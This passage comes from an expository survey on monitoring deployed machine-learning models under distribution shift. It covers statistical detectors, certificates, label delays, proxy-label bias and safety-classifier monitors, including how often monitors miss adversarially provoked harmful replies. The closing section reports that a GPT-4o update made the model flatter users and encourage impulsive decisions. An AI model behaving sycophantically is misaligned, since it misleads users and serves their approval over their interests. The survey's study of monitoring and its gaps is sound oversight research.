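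Leest and colleagues avoid this problem by collecting more information. A log can record which rows failed to match or how old each table is, which identifies the fault without labels. They then reproduce the fault and the change in subscribers separately on the labelled data and combine the two. In their experiments, which added simulated faults to real data, this generally improved the estimates. The method helps only with faults that somebody thought to log, and it would still not detect a change in how real subscribers behave at a given level of activity.

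### Estimating the errors of safety classifiers

The internal states of large language models are another kind of extra information. Many applications send each prompt and response through a safety classifier, often itself a language model, before showing the response to the user. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) estimates how often such a classifier's verdicts conflict with the written policy of the company that uses it.

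One method trains small linear models, called probes, on a safety classifier's internal state to predict whether its verdict is wrong. One probe handles "safe" verdicts, where an error means letting harmful content through, and another handles "unsafe" verdicts, where an error means blocking something harmless. Another language model, GPT-5-Nano, provides the training labels by judging examples against the policy. In operation, the system needs no labels and reverses a verdict if the estimated chance of an error is above one half. Across three classifiers and two datasets, this caught between 29 and 81 percent of the unsafe content that the classifiers had passed.

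The same estimates can be used for monitoring. Their average gives an estimated error rate, and an alarm goes off when low-confidence verdicts stay more frequent than on normal traffic. Sandoval and Topcu tested this on the classifier Llama-Guard-3 by gradually adding content from ten categories of harm that they had left out of the probes' training. The monitor detected all ten categories in all 100 runs, typically when the new content made up 11.5 percent of traffic. The classifier's blocking rate would be a poor signal here, since harmful content it misses does not raise that rate.

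These results are encouraging because the probes recognised errors in categories they had not seen. But the averages are valid estimates only while the probes are calibrated to current traffic, which is an assumption about the shift. Sandoval and Topcu acknowledge that accuracy can change undetected if the monitored rates stay the same. They also drew their "attacks" from existing datasets, so nobody was trying to fool the probes. The probes learn to predict the judgments of GPT-5-Nano, which agreed with human labels on 92 to 93 percent of items, so they will also learn any consistent mistakes it makes in interpreting the policy.

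### Certificates for a new batch

The methods above produce estimates that may be wrong without warning. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, ask for a guarantee instead. Their learner receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled inputs from Q, and it either rejects the new inputs or accepts them and outputs a classifier. It has to meet two conditions, each with high probability:

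- **Soundness:** if the learner accepts, its classifier has an error of at most ε under Q.
- **Completeness:** if the inputs have the same distribution under P and Q, the learner accepts.

Inputs under P must follow a known, well-behaved distribution such as a Gaussian, but inputs under Q can follow any distribution. In the simplest version, called the realizable case, some classifier in the chosen class labels every input correctly under both P and Q, which rules out both misspecification and concept shift.

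A two-sample test lacks soundness, because failing to find a difference puts no limit on the error. Here the learner may accept clearly shifted inputs if it can prove that the shift does no harm.

#### The disagreement-region test

A halfspace is a classifier with a flat boundary, such as a straight line across a plane. Suppose two features follow a standard Gaussian distribution under P, the true boundary is a line through the origin, and the training examples determine its angle to within 1 degree. Every line still possible, including the true one, gives the same label to any point more than 1 degree away from the learned line, so the learned classifier must be right about those points. Its mistakes can lie only in the two thin wedges within 1 degree of the learned line, which contain 4/360, or 1.1 percent, of the inputs under P.

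The learner tests new inputs by counting what share of them fall in the wedges. If 2 percent do, the learner's error is at most about 2 percent, regardless of where the other inputs have moved. If 30 percent do, the learner rejects the new inputs. A thousand inputs are enough to measure a share of 2 percent to within about a percentage point, regardless of the number of features.

More features make training harder. With 100 features, about 14 percent of the inputs under P lie within 1 degree of the boundary, so the learner has to determine the boundary's direction roughly ten times more precisely to reduce that share to 1.4 percent. For boundaries through the origin, the number of examples this takes grows only as a power of the number of features.

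#### The moment-matching test

The wedge method fails if the boundary may lie far from the origin. With 100 features, a boundary 10 standard deviations out leaves practically every training input on the same side. All the training labels are then identical, so they provide no information about the boundary's direction. For about half of all ordinary inputs, some possible boundary would give the other label.

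The learner can still predict the one label it has seen if it can show that few new inputs lie beyond a boundary it cannot locate. It does this by comparing the new inputs' moments, which are averages of products of features such as x₁² or x₁x₂, with the Gaussian values. If the averages of all single features and all products of two features match, the new inputs have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1 percent of them can then lie more than 10 standard deviations out in any given direction. If the averages for products of up to four features also match, the limit falls to 0.03 percent.

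For other classes of classifier, Klivans and colleagues use moments more generally. The learner fits a polynomial of degree k to the training labels and predicts with its sign. The squared difference between two such polynomials is a polynomial of degree 2k, so its average depends only on moments up to that degree. If those moments match under P and Q, two polynomials that are close under P are also close under Q. To extend this to the true classifier, Klivans and colleagues bound it below and above by two polynomials that are close together under P. These bounds hold at every point, so they still hold when the input distribution changes.

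#### Why this is cheaper than comparing distributions

A test that compares whole distributions has to check for every possible difference. If each of 100 features can be high or low, there are about 10³⁰ combinations, and the number of samples the test needs grows exponentially with the number of features. The learner only has to check for differences that could cause a classifier in its class to make errors. With 100 features, there are about 4.6 million moments up to degree four, few enough for a computer to check.

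The saving depends on a simple class. Klivans and colleagues prove that for monotone functions, whose output never falls when an input rises, any such learner needs at least 2^(0.04d) examples from P or Q once d, the number of features, is large enough. At 1,000 features, this formula gives about a trillion. The same lower bound holds for convex sets. Developers who choose a more flexible class to avoid misspecification can therefore lose the ability to certify anything.

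### Rejecting less

Moment matching can also reject inputs for trivial reasons. If one input in 10,000 moves 100 standard deviations away along some direction, the variance there doubles, although no classifier's error can change by more than 0.01 percentage points. Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024), in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, relax the test. They require only that no low-degree polynomial has a much larger average square under Q than under P. If a polynomial fails, they remove the inputs on which its square is huge, since nearly all of them must be outliers, and test again. Their learner accepts shifts of up to a constant times ε in total variation distance.

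The same technique applies to PQ learning, an earlier framework in which the classifier can decline to predict on individual inputs instead of rejecting the whole batch. The classifier must predict wrongly on at most a fraction ε of inputs from Q and decline at most a fraction ε of inputs from P. It therefore declines at most a fraction TV(P, Q) + ε of inputs from Q, which is small when the shift is small. An operator would want this behavior from an OOD detector, and unlike the detectors in common use, this method comes with a proof. But the proof covers only simple classes, such as halfspaces and small decision trees, and requires the training inputs to be Gaussian or random bit strings.

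Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, extend the certificates to neural networks that predict a number. Their assumptions are:

- The network's activation functions are Lipschitz, which means that their slope is bounded.
- The inputs under P are either bounded, with an extra condition on how their moments grow, or have tails that shrink faster than exponentially.
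- The outcomes do not have extreme tails under P or Q. A bound on some moment higher than the second is enough, and some bound of this kind is unavoidable.

They assume nothing about the inputs under Q. For networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units and bounded inputs, the running time is polynomial. For general Lipschitz networks, it grows exponentially with the number of units in the first layer and even faster with depth, which rules out anything like a modern language model. The learner also trains its own predictor, by a form of polynomial regression, so an operator can't use the learner to certify a network already in service.

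### The part of the error that no test sees

The realizable case assumes away the problems that monitoring was meant to deal with. Without that assumption, the guarantee contains another term:

λ = min over f in the class of [ error of f under P + error of f under Q ]

λ is the smallest total error that any single classifier in the class could achieve on the two distributions. If one classifier does well on both, λ is small. The learner is guaranteed an error of at most a constant times λ, plus ε. In the general theorem for moment matching, the constant is 32, so a λ of 3 percent allows an error of 96 percent. The regression version for neural networks has a constant of 1 but adds the best achievable training error.

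A better proof could reduce the constant, but Klivans and colleagues show that it couldn't remove λ. Two worlds can have the same input distribution under both P and Q and differ only in the labels under Q. In the first, the labels are the same under Q as under P, so λ is zero, and completeness requires the learner to accept and output an accurate classifier. In the second, every input's label under Q is the opposite of its label under P. A classifier that is right about an input under one distribution is then wrong about it under the other, so λ is 1. The learner receives the same data in both worlds, so in the second it accepts just as often and outputs the same classifier, which is now wrong about almost every input from Q. An error bound that holds in both worlds therefore can't be much smaller than λ.

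Klivans and colleagues call this construction contrived, and complete reversals are rare, but partial reversals have the same effect. If the inputs stay the same and the correct label changes for 10 percent of them, every classifier is wrong about each of those inputs either before or after the change, so λ is at least 10 percent.

Misspecification can make λ large even without concept shift. Suppose a drug works only at doses between 1 and 2 units, and developers fit a model that predicts success above a single cutoff dose. The validation doses are spread evenly from 0 to 2. A cutoff at 1 makes no mistakes on them, and the data determine it very precisely. Then doctors begin to prescribe doses between 2 and 3. Every cutoff that fits the validation data predicts success at those doses. The disagreement-region test finds no new patients near the cutoff, where predictions are uncertain, so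 it accepts. An idealised version of D3M would also raise no alarm. Yet the prediction is wrong for every new patient, even though the effect of a given dose has not changed. Here λ is 0.5, because a cutoff high enough to be right about all the new doses is wrong about half of the old ones.

A plain comparison of inputs would raise an alarm at once, since no dose above 2 occurred at validation, but it would raise the same alarm if the drug kept working at higher doses. The disagreement methods can ignore such harmless changes only by assuming that the class of models is right about the new inputs, and monitoring was supposed to make that assumption unnecessary. Unlabelled inputs cannot show whether the assumption holds, because λ depends on outcomes under Q. An operator with enough of those outcomes to estimate λ could use them to measure the deployed model's error directly.

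## Monitoring with labels and the harm done before an alarm

An operator who learns the correct outputs (labels), even late or for only some inputs, can measure the error rate instead of inferring it. This catches shifts that no input monitor can detect. But labels arrive after the model has acted, so some harm has usually occurred before the alarm. The amount of harm depends on the size of the shift, the speed of labelling and the number of false alarms the operator will accept.

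### Why inputs cannot reveal pure concept shift

Pure concept shift leaves the distribution of the inputs unchanged. Let T be any number that a monitor computes from the inputs, and let A be any range of values. If Q(x) = P(x), then

Q( T(x) in A ) = Q( x in T⁻¹(A) ) = P( x in T⁻¹(A) ) = P( T(x) in A )

where T⁻¹(A) is the set of inputs for which T falls in A. So T has the same distribution after the shift as before it. A fixed model's predictions, confidence and internal features are all functions of the inputs, and so is its disagreement with other fixed models. The argument therefore covers label-free error estimates as well as two-sample tests and OOD detectors. After a pure concept shift, each of them raises an alarm exactly as often as it would have raised a false one.

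Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, tested four label-free signals on 1.37 million loans from the lender Lending Club. He trained a model on loans from 2008 and applied it to each later year up to 2018. The signals tracked the input features and the model's scores, confidence and prediction entropy. He then reversed the recorded outcomes of some loans, from 3 percent in 2009 to 25 percent from 2013 onwards. This did not change any of the signals in any year. The signals never use outcomes, so any change would have meant a bug, and Solozobov presents the result as a check on his software.

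Solozobov's results without any reversed outcomes are more informative. Borrowers changed so much over the decade that two of the four signals were already over their thresholds in 2009, and all four were over them from 2012 onwards. A lender using this system would have had every alarm on for seven years, whether or not a quarter of the outcomes had changed. He describes using one model for so long as a stress test, and a lender who retrained regularly would have had fewer alarms.

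### How common concept shift is

Concept shift seems to be common in tabular data, where each input is a row of recorded facts. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, studied 169 cases in which a model lost more than 8 percentage points of accuracy when moved from one population to another. They compared the model's error in the two populations on the kinds of input that occur in both, where any difference must come from a change in how the outcome relates to the input. This change accounted for most of the loss in 80 or 87 percent of the cases, depending on which of the paper's two counts one uses.

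For example, a model trained in California to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 lost 10.3 points in Puerto Rico, and 89 percent of the loss came from the changed relation. Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables are the usual reason. People with the same job and education may earn different amounts in two places because of economic conditions that aren't in the data. An expanded version of the study, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* by Wang, Liu and colleagues, covers eight datasets instead of five and still finds that concept shift is the most common kind.

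This evidence has limits for monitoring. Nearly all the cases compare places, while a monitor usually follows one service over time. In the one comparison over time, between public health insurance data from 2010 and 2017, accuracy fell by 6.4 points and concept shift explained only 13 percent of the loss. Liu and colleagues also expect strong concept shift to be rarer in images and text, because a picture or a sentence usually contains most of the information needed to label it. Concept shift also rarely occurs without some change in the inputs. Californians and Puerto Ricans differ in their recorded features too, so an input monitor would probably have raised an alarm, though it could not have measured how much accuracy the model had lost.

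### Monitoring the error rate

With labels, the operator can track errors directly. Solozobov names three standard detectors. DDM records the lowest error rate so far and raises an alarm when the current rate is about three standard deviations above it. EDDM tracks the number of inputs between errors. ADWIN keeps a window of recent results and discards the older part when its average differs too much from that of the newer part.

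Detectors that update after every label must account for repeated testing. If an operator applies an ordinary 5 percent test to all the data after each new label, chance fluctuations in the error rate are certain to cross the limit eventually, even if nothing has changed. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried dividing the allowance for false alarms among the tests. If each test gets half as much as the one before, a total allowance of 10 percent leaves only 0.01 percent for the tenth test, which loses most of its power.

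They use a confidence sequence instead. This is a series of bounds, updated with each label, that are all correct at once with high probability. For a lower bound Lₜ on the true error rate after t labels, the requirement is

probability that Lₜ ever exceeds the true error rate ≤ δ

One way to construct such a bound is to imagine a gambler who bets that the error rate is above some value r. If the error rate is r or less and the odds are fair, the gambler cannot expect to make money, and the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 5 percent. The bound Lₜ is the lowest r against which the gambler has not yet reached $20. Because the 5 percent limit applies to the whole sequence of bets, the operator can check the bound as often as they like.

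The monitor also needs an upper bound U on the validation error and a tolerance chosen in advance. It raises an alarm when

Lₜ > U + tolerance

The model from the start erred on 5 percent of 10,000 held-out examples, which gave an upper bound of 6.2 percent. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the alarm goes off when Lₜ passes 11.2 percent. If the model's error rate after release is 20 percent, a simple confidence sequence will typically raise the alarm after about 250 labels. A test that allowed only one look would need about 190, so being able to look at any time takes about 60 more labels here. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that bounds adapted to the variance of the losses, such as the betting bound, raise the alarm sooner than simpler ones.

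In their experiments, the monitor ignored many visible but harmless changes. They distorted handwritten digits in several ways and set the tolerance at 10 points. Only moving the digits sideways or up and down consistently raised an alarm, although this is arguably the mildest distortion to the human eye. With photographs, only the thickest of three levels of artificial fog consistently did enough damage to raise one. Hinder and colleagues consider ignoring harmless changes a drawback for engineers who want to find every change, including those caused by a faulty sensor, but it suits an operator who wants to know only about harm.

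The guarantee holds for any kind of shift, but when conditions vary it applies to the average error since monitoring began. Suppose the model errs on 5 percent of its first 10,000 labelled inputs after release and on 20 percent after that. The average reaches 11.2 percent only after another 7,000 labelled inputs. To avoid this delay, Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every input and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is no longer limited to δ, but the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ inputs.

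Comparing a model's current score with a fixed validation score helps detect slow decline. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 on patients from 2017 to 2019. Among 100 patients, 11 of them with sepsis, the model would miss about one more case than it did originally and raise about seven more false alarms. A detector that compared each month only with the month before could easily miss a decline spread over so many years.

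### Adding labels made by another model

People can rarely label everything. Zhang and colleagues reduce the number of true labels needed by having a second model, the judge, label the rest. They estimate the error rate as

judge's estimate on unlabelled inputs + (true error − judge's estimate) on labelled inputs

Suppose the judge finds errors in 12 percent of the unlabelled cases. In the labelled cases, it finds errors in 10 percent, while people find them in 14 percent. The judge's figure for the labelled cases is 4 points too low, so the method adds 4 points to the 12 percent and estimates an error rate of 16 percent. This correction keeps the estimate right on average however bad the judge is, and a good judge makes the estimate less noisy. The method also uses past data to adjust how heavily it relies on the judge. The estimates then go into a confidence sequence as before.

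In the language-model test, the deployed system was Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that answered exam questions. Each step included one question with a true label and 15 without labels. From step 200, the researchers added questions that a larger model had failed. The true average error passed the permitted level at step 280. The monitor raised its alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for a monitor that used only true labels.

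Better judges shortened the delay. When the weight on the judge was adjusted automatically, the average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest judge and at step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1. A perfect judge would do as well as people labelling all 16 questions per step, but the average error would still not pass the limit until step 280. At 16 questions per step, an alarm at step 500 means the system had answered 4,800 questions since the change. In an image test, where noise increased gradually, the error passed its limit at step 600, and the alarms came at about step 760 with the judge and 800 without it. A monitor that used no true labels never raised an alarm.

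### The shortest possible delay

These delays partly reflect the particular methods, but there is also a limit that no monitor can beat. Let γ be the average number of inputs between false alarms when nothing has changed. In 1971 the statistician Gary Lorden showed that, for very large γ, the shortest achievable mean delay is about

ln(γ) / KL(Q‖P)

Each input after the change supplies KL(Q‖P) units of evidence on average, and a monitor that gives a false alarm only once in γ inputs needs about ln(γ) units before it can raise an alarm. Lorden defines delay as the worst case over when the change happens and what data came before it. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) gives the same limit for a milder definition of delay that averages over the earlier data.

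A simple procedure called CUSUM reaches the limit as γ grows, as *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, explains. It keeps a running total of evidence:

Sₜ = max( 0, Sₜ₋₁ + ln( Q(zₜ) / P(zₜ) ) )

Here zₜ is what the monitor observes at input t. Observations that are more likely after the change than before it raise the total, and others lower it, but never below zero. The alarm goes off when the total reaches a threshold. *Robust Quickest Correlation Change Detection in High-Dimensional Random Vectors* (2024) notes that a threshold of ln(γ) is always high enough to keep false alarms at least γ inputs apart on average.

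Suppose a model fails on every input in one small region and on no others. At validation, one input in 100,000 fell in this region, and after a shift one in 1,000 does. The monitor is given the region and both rates, and the operator accepts one false alarm per million inputs. Each failure adds ln(100), or 4.6, to the total, and every other input subtracts about 0.001. The threshold is ln(1,000,000), or 13.8, so an alarm normally requires four failures within about 4,600 inputs. The formula gives a delay of 3,800 inputs, in which about four failures occur.

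If the region instead grows from 1 percent of inputs to 1.1 percent, the formula gives 280,000 inputs. About 3,100 failures occur in that time, of which 2,800 would have happened anyway and 280 are due to the shift.

Both figures are too high for the best possible monitor, because a million is not large enough for the formula to be accurate. In the rare-failure case, an alarm after two failures within 4,600 inputs would be false only about once in 2.3 million inputs, which is already better than the operator asked for. The cautious threshold of 13.8 is unnecessarily strict. Adjusting it to allow roughly one false alarm per million inputs gives much shorter delays:

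| Share of inputs in the failing region | Delay by the formula | Extra failures | Delay with an adjusted threshold | Extra failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 3,800 | 4 | 2,000 | 2 |
| From 1% to 1.1% | 280,000 | 280 | 61,000 | 61 |

Either way, the smaller relative change does far more damage before the alarm. For small changes, the delay grows with the inverse square of their size. If the region grew from 1 percent to only 1.05 percent, the formula would give a delay of 1.1 million inputs. Extra failures would accumulate half as fast but for four times as long, so about 560 would occur before the alarm. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) gives a detector whose delay has the same inverse-square limit for every change in an average that is larger than a chosen size. It also notes that no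 single limit can cover all changes, however small.

The false alarm rate affects the delay less, because the delay depends only on the logarithm of γ. By the formula, an operator who wanted one false alarm per 100 million inputs instead of one per million would wait only a third longer to detect a shift.

The examples assume the operator knows which region is failing. A monitor that had to watch 1,000 candidate regions at once would need a threshold of about 20.7 to keep the same overall rate of false alarms, and by the formula it would take 50% longer to detect the shift. An operator who did know the region would not need to detect a shift, because they could send every input from that region to a person. At the rate seen in validation, that would be 10 inputs per million. The arithmetic in the examples also applies when nobody knows the region but every failure is recorded immediately,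 and in that case the operator cannot avoid the failures counted in the table.

### Alarms inside a single answer

The delay formula also applies within a single answer from a language model. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) studies how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the model produces between the start of a false statement and an alarm. The detectors use 33 measurements per token, including the probability the model gave it. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the formula gives a minimum delay of 1.3 tokens.

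Real detectors are much slower. The best ones took 11 to 13 tokens to flag the false passages they caught. False passages last about 11 tokens on average, so the alarm usually came near the end of the passage or after it. These detectors also caught fewer than a third of the passages, and the delay was 56 to 66 tokens when the misses were counted. Even this performance would mean roughly one false alarm per answer, since the answers averaged about 120 tokens.

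Itkin attributes most of the gap to the scores, which use only about a fifth of the information in the measurements. That estimate is shaky because it assumes the measurements follow a simple Gaussian model, which Itkin also blames for another detector's poor results.

A slow alarm can still prevent harm if nobody has acted on the answer yet. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) test a monitor that can stop an answer partway if a second model's running score of the text drops below a threshold. When the monitor caught a wrong solution to a mathematics problem, it did so about halfway through on average. A service could discard these solutions before anyone read them if it withheld each answer until it was complete, but not if it showed the text as it was written.

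The monitor caught nearly all harmful text when the scoring model had been trained for that task, but less than 80 percent in a set of conversations where people had tried to provoke harmful replies. Its guarantee on false alarms holds only if the examples used to set the threshold come from the same distribution as the deployment data, so a shift can invalidate the guarantee.

### Late and missing labels

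In many applications, more harm happens during the wait for labels than during the statistical delay. Solozobov reports that the outcome of a suspected card fraud takes 30 to 180 days to settle, and that of a consumer loan takes 12 to 36 months. Suppose a service handles 10,000 inputs a day and its failure rate rises to one in 1,000. The best monitor would need about two failures to detect the increase. If outcomes take 30 days to arrive, 300 failures will have happened before the operator learns of the first.

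Labelling only a sample also slows detection. If people check one input in 100 and the operator still accepts one false alarm per million inputs, the formula's delay for the rare-failure example rises from 3,800 to about 255,000 inputs, and about 255 failures occur in that time. The sample must also be random, or at least chosen by rules that the analyst can correct for. A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, so it has no labels for the people it wrongly refused. Faster labelling also does not help if the labels are a poor proxy for the outcome of interest.

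Operators who face long delays in getting labels often monitor inputs instead. *Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2024) defends this as reasonable, since the events that change outcomes often change inputs too. But as with the music service's subscribers, inputs alone cannot show whether a given event has made the model wrong.

### Failures that must not happen even once

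If a single failure would be a catastrophe, counting failures is not an acceptable way to detect a shift, because even an alarm at the first failure would come too late. A record without failures is also weak evidence that failures are rare. After n inputs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3/n at 95 percent confidence, so it takes three million such inputs to show that the rate is below one in a million.

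One alternative is to count less serious events that tend to accompany the failure. Suppose that a vehicle has 100 near misses for every accident, and that a shift raises both rates tenfold, near misses from one trip in 1,000 to one in 100 and accidents from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000. With one false alarm per million trips, the formula gives a delay of 98,000 trips for a monitor that counts accidents, and about ten accidents happen in that time. A monitor that counts near misses takes about 1,000 trips, with 0.1 expected accidents. This works only if the shift raises both rates together. The monitor would miss a new kind of accident that isn't preceded by near misses.

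Otherwise the check has to come before the action, as when a person approves every high-stakes decision or the system refuses any input that an OOD detector flags. Approval takes a person's time on each of those decisions, and refusal means the system gives no output for each flagged input, even if no shift ever happens.

### Alarm fatigue

People stop responding to alarms that are usually false or unimportant. A company that tests 100 models every day with five monitors each, at a 1 percent false-alarm rate, gets five false alarms a day. Leest and colleagues quote an engineer who found it hard to cope with "that alert fatigue" and to know when to act. The engineers on call often look after models that other teams built, and know little about what those models are for.

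A higher threshold reduces alarms caused by chance. If the operator has labels, a tolerance on the error rate also removes alarms caused by harmless shifts.

Hospitals have a similar problem with model alerts. Many American hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. To reduce alert fatigue, many hospitals let staff mute its alerts for a time. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* simulated this muting and found that the model's AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. This is probably because patients who later develop sepsis often trigger early false alerts, and muting the model then also silences the alerts that come when sepsis is near. An operator who mutes a shift monitor after a false alarm similarly risks missing a real shift.

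### What follows an alarm

In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first patient with COVID-19, the University of Michigan paused the Epic model's alerts because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* later compared the number of alerts before and during the pandemic. The total rose by 43 percent, according to Healthcare IT News.

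The researchers suggest that dataset shift may have caused the increase, since the model had not been designed around patients with the new disease. But the patients were also sicker on average, partly because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery. More than a quarter of the COVID-19 patients in the first wave went to intensive care or died. Many of the extra alerts may therefore have been correct, though even correct alerts can disrupt the work of overstretched staff. The nurses noticed the change within weeks without a statistical test, but they could not tell from the number of alerts alone whether the model had become less accurate. Pausing the model relieved the staff but also removed any useful warnings.

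An operator usually has milder options than withdrawal. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, lists recalibration, a fallback system, an audit, human review and suspension of a single feature. Solozobov proposes matching the response to the severity of the alarm, from more manual review to a full return to an earlier system.

The right choice also depends on what has changed. Leest and colleagues suggest bringing back an older version of the model for a recurring shift, such as a seasonal one, retraining after an abrupt and lasting change, and using a simpler model during a short disruption. An older model helps only if its training data resemble the new conditions. Retraining after a concept shift requires new labels, because the old ones reflect the old relation between inputs and outcomes. Deferring cases to people works only if there are enough reviewers.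 If 20 reviewers can each handle 100 cases a day, they can review 2,000 of a service's 10,000 daily inputs, so the operator has to decide which cases to send them and what to do with the other 8,000.

Restarting the model requires validating it again. Xie points out that an alarm may require the operator to suspend the old calibration guarantees and rebuild them under the new conditions. If the error rate is near 5 percent, measuring it to within a percentage point at 95 percent confidence takes about 1,800 random labelled cases from the new distribution. If labels take a year to arrive, the operator must either keep using the fallback for that year or run the model without a valid estimate of its error.

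## When the target is wrong and nothing shifts

Monitoring with labels measures how well a model predicts the recorded outcomes. If those outcomes are a poor proxy for what people want, the model can do harm from its first day in use, even though the inputs, the labels and the measured error rate stay as they were at validation.

### An error that the labels share

Let g be the true outcome, such as how ill a patient will be next year, and let y be the proxy that developers record instead. Write the proxy as

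y = g + b(x) + noise

where b(x) is the average error of the proxy at input x, and the noise averages zero at every input. With enough data and a flexible enough form, a model trained on y predicts the average proxy at each input, which is the average true outcome plus b(x). Its expected squared errors are then

error against the proxy = average variance of y given x

error against the goal = average variance of g given x + average of b(x)²

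A validation set measures only the first of these, which does not contain b(x). More data brings the model closer to the proxy but does not change the b(x)² term.

Noise does little harm when the outcome is a number, since it averages out, but it matters more for yes/no labels. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) shows that the bias at an input is the difference between the probabilities of the two kinds of mislabelling, so even random mistakes cause bias unless the two cancel. If 10 percent of patients are ill, and clerks mislabel 5 percent of the ill and 5 percent of the healthy, the records show 14 percent ill, because there are more healthy patients to mislabel.

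Suppose a hospital wants to offer extra care to patients who will become seriously ill within a year, but trains a model to predict who will have a large medical bill. Patients in groups A and B are equally ill, but half of the seriously ill patients in group B cannot get to a doctor, so they have no large bill.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who become seriously ill | 20% | 20% |
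| Patients with a large bill | 20% | 10% |
| Model's average prediction | 20% | 10% |
| Prediction minus share with a large bill | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction minus share seriously ill | 0 | −10 points |

The model is perfectly calibrated in both groups when checked against bills. If it gives everyone in a group the same prediction, and the hospital offers extra care to anyone whose prediction is above 15 percent, everyone in group A qualifies and nobody in group B does.

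If nothing changes in the following year, every number in the table stays the same, and a two-sample test on the inputs raises an alarm only by chance. The earlier bound on how far error can move still holds, but only for error measured against bills. A monitor that uses new bills as labels shows no gap in either group, so the model appears to work. Fairness checks can mislead in the same way. According to *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024), a classifier trained on a biased outcome can appear to satisfy a fairness metric because the metric has inherited the bias.

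The monitor would raise an alarm if the proxy got better. Suppose a new bus line lets everyone in group B reach a doctor, and the share of the group with a large bill rises from 10 to 20 percent. The model now underpredicts large bills in group B by 10 points. The monitor therefore signals a harmful shift, although the model is as wrong about illness as before.

### When a better fit makes a worse model

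A model that fits a proxy better can predict the true target worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) gives the example of a court that wants to predict crime but has records only of arrests. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer offences, because police there catch a larger share of offences, but is also more likely to be arrested again. If neighbourhood has little to do with crime itself, adding it to the model will improve predictions of arrests while making predictions of crime less accurate.

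They prove a general version for models that are linear in the feature in question. If, given the other features, this feature is positively correlated with the proxy and negatively with the true outcome, or the reverse, leaving it out reduces the squared error on the true outcome. Developers who compared the models with and without the feature on held-out arrests would pick the worse one. If the proxy differs from the true outcome only by independent noise, extra features help as usual.

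### A health score that predicted costs

The two-group example simplifies a real case. American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programs that give people with complex needs extra nursing and appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the inputs, scores and training target of one widely used algorithm for 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the next year. The researchers compared the scores with patients' actual costs in that next year, then with their illness, measured using diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure readings.

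The algorithm treated Black and White patients about equally in terms of costs. Among patients with the top 5 percent of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile, above which the hospital automatically selected patients for the program, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. This gap in illness arose because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of conditions, so an accurate prediction of costs had to understate how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that barriers to access, lower trust in the health system and discrimination all contribute to the lower costs. They estimate that removing the gap in illness would have raised the Black share of the automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

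This harm required no change in the inputs. It was present in the data the developers used to train the algorithm to predict costs, and it would last as long as the pattern of spending did. Outside validation used the same proxy. The Society of Actuaries scored the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, on how well they predicted costs.

To see how much the label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on the same inputs and changed only the label. For the 3 percent of held-out patients whom each model ranked highest, they found:

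| Label used for training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Of the three models, the one trained on total costs predicts costs best, so a developer who validated on costs would have had no reason to change it. The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. With a label that combined health and costs, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 percent.

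The count of chronic conditions is also imperfect because it includes only diagnosed conditions. If Black patients see doctors less often, the true gap may be larger than the measured one.

Removing features helped too, even when the model still predicted the wrong label. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two cost-prediction models on a synthetic version of the same data. One used 150 features, and the other used the 128 that remained after removing demographics and past costs. The smaller model identified more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic conditions, whatever the size of the program.

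### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Neither the inputs nor the model changed in the hospital's case, whereas OpenAI's problem with sycophancy in April 2025 came from a model update it released that month. The update made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review.

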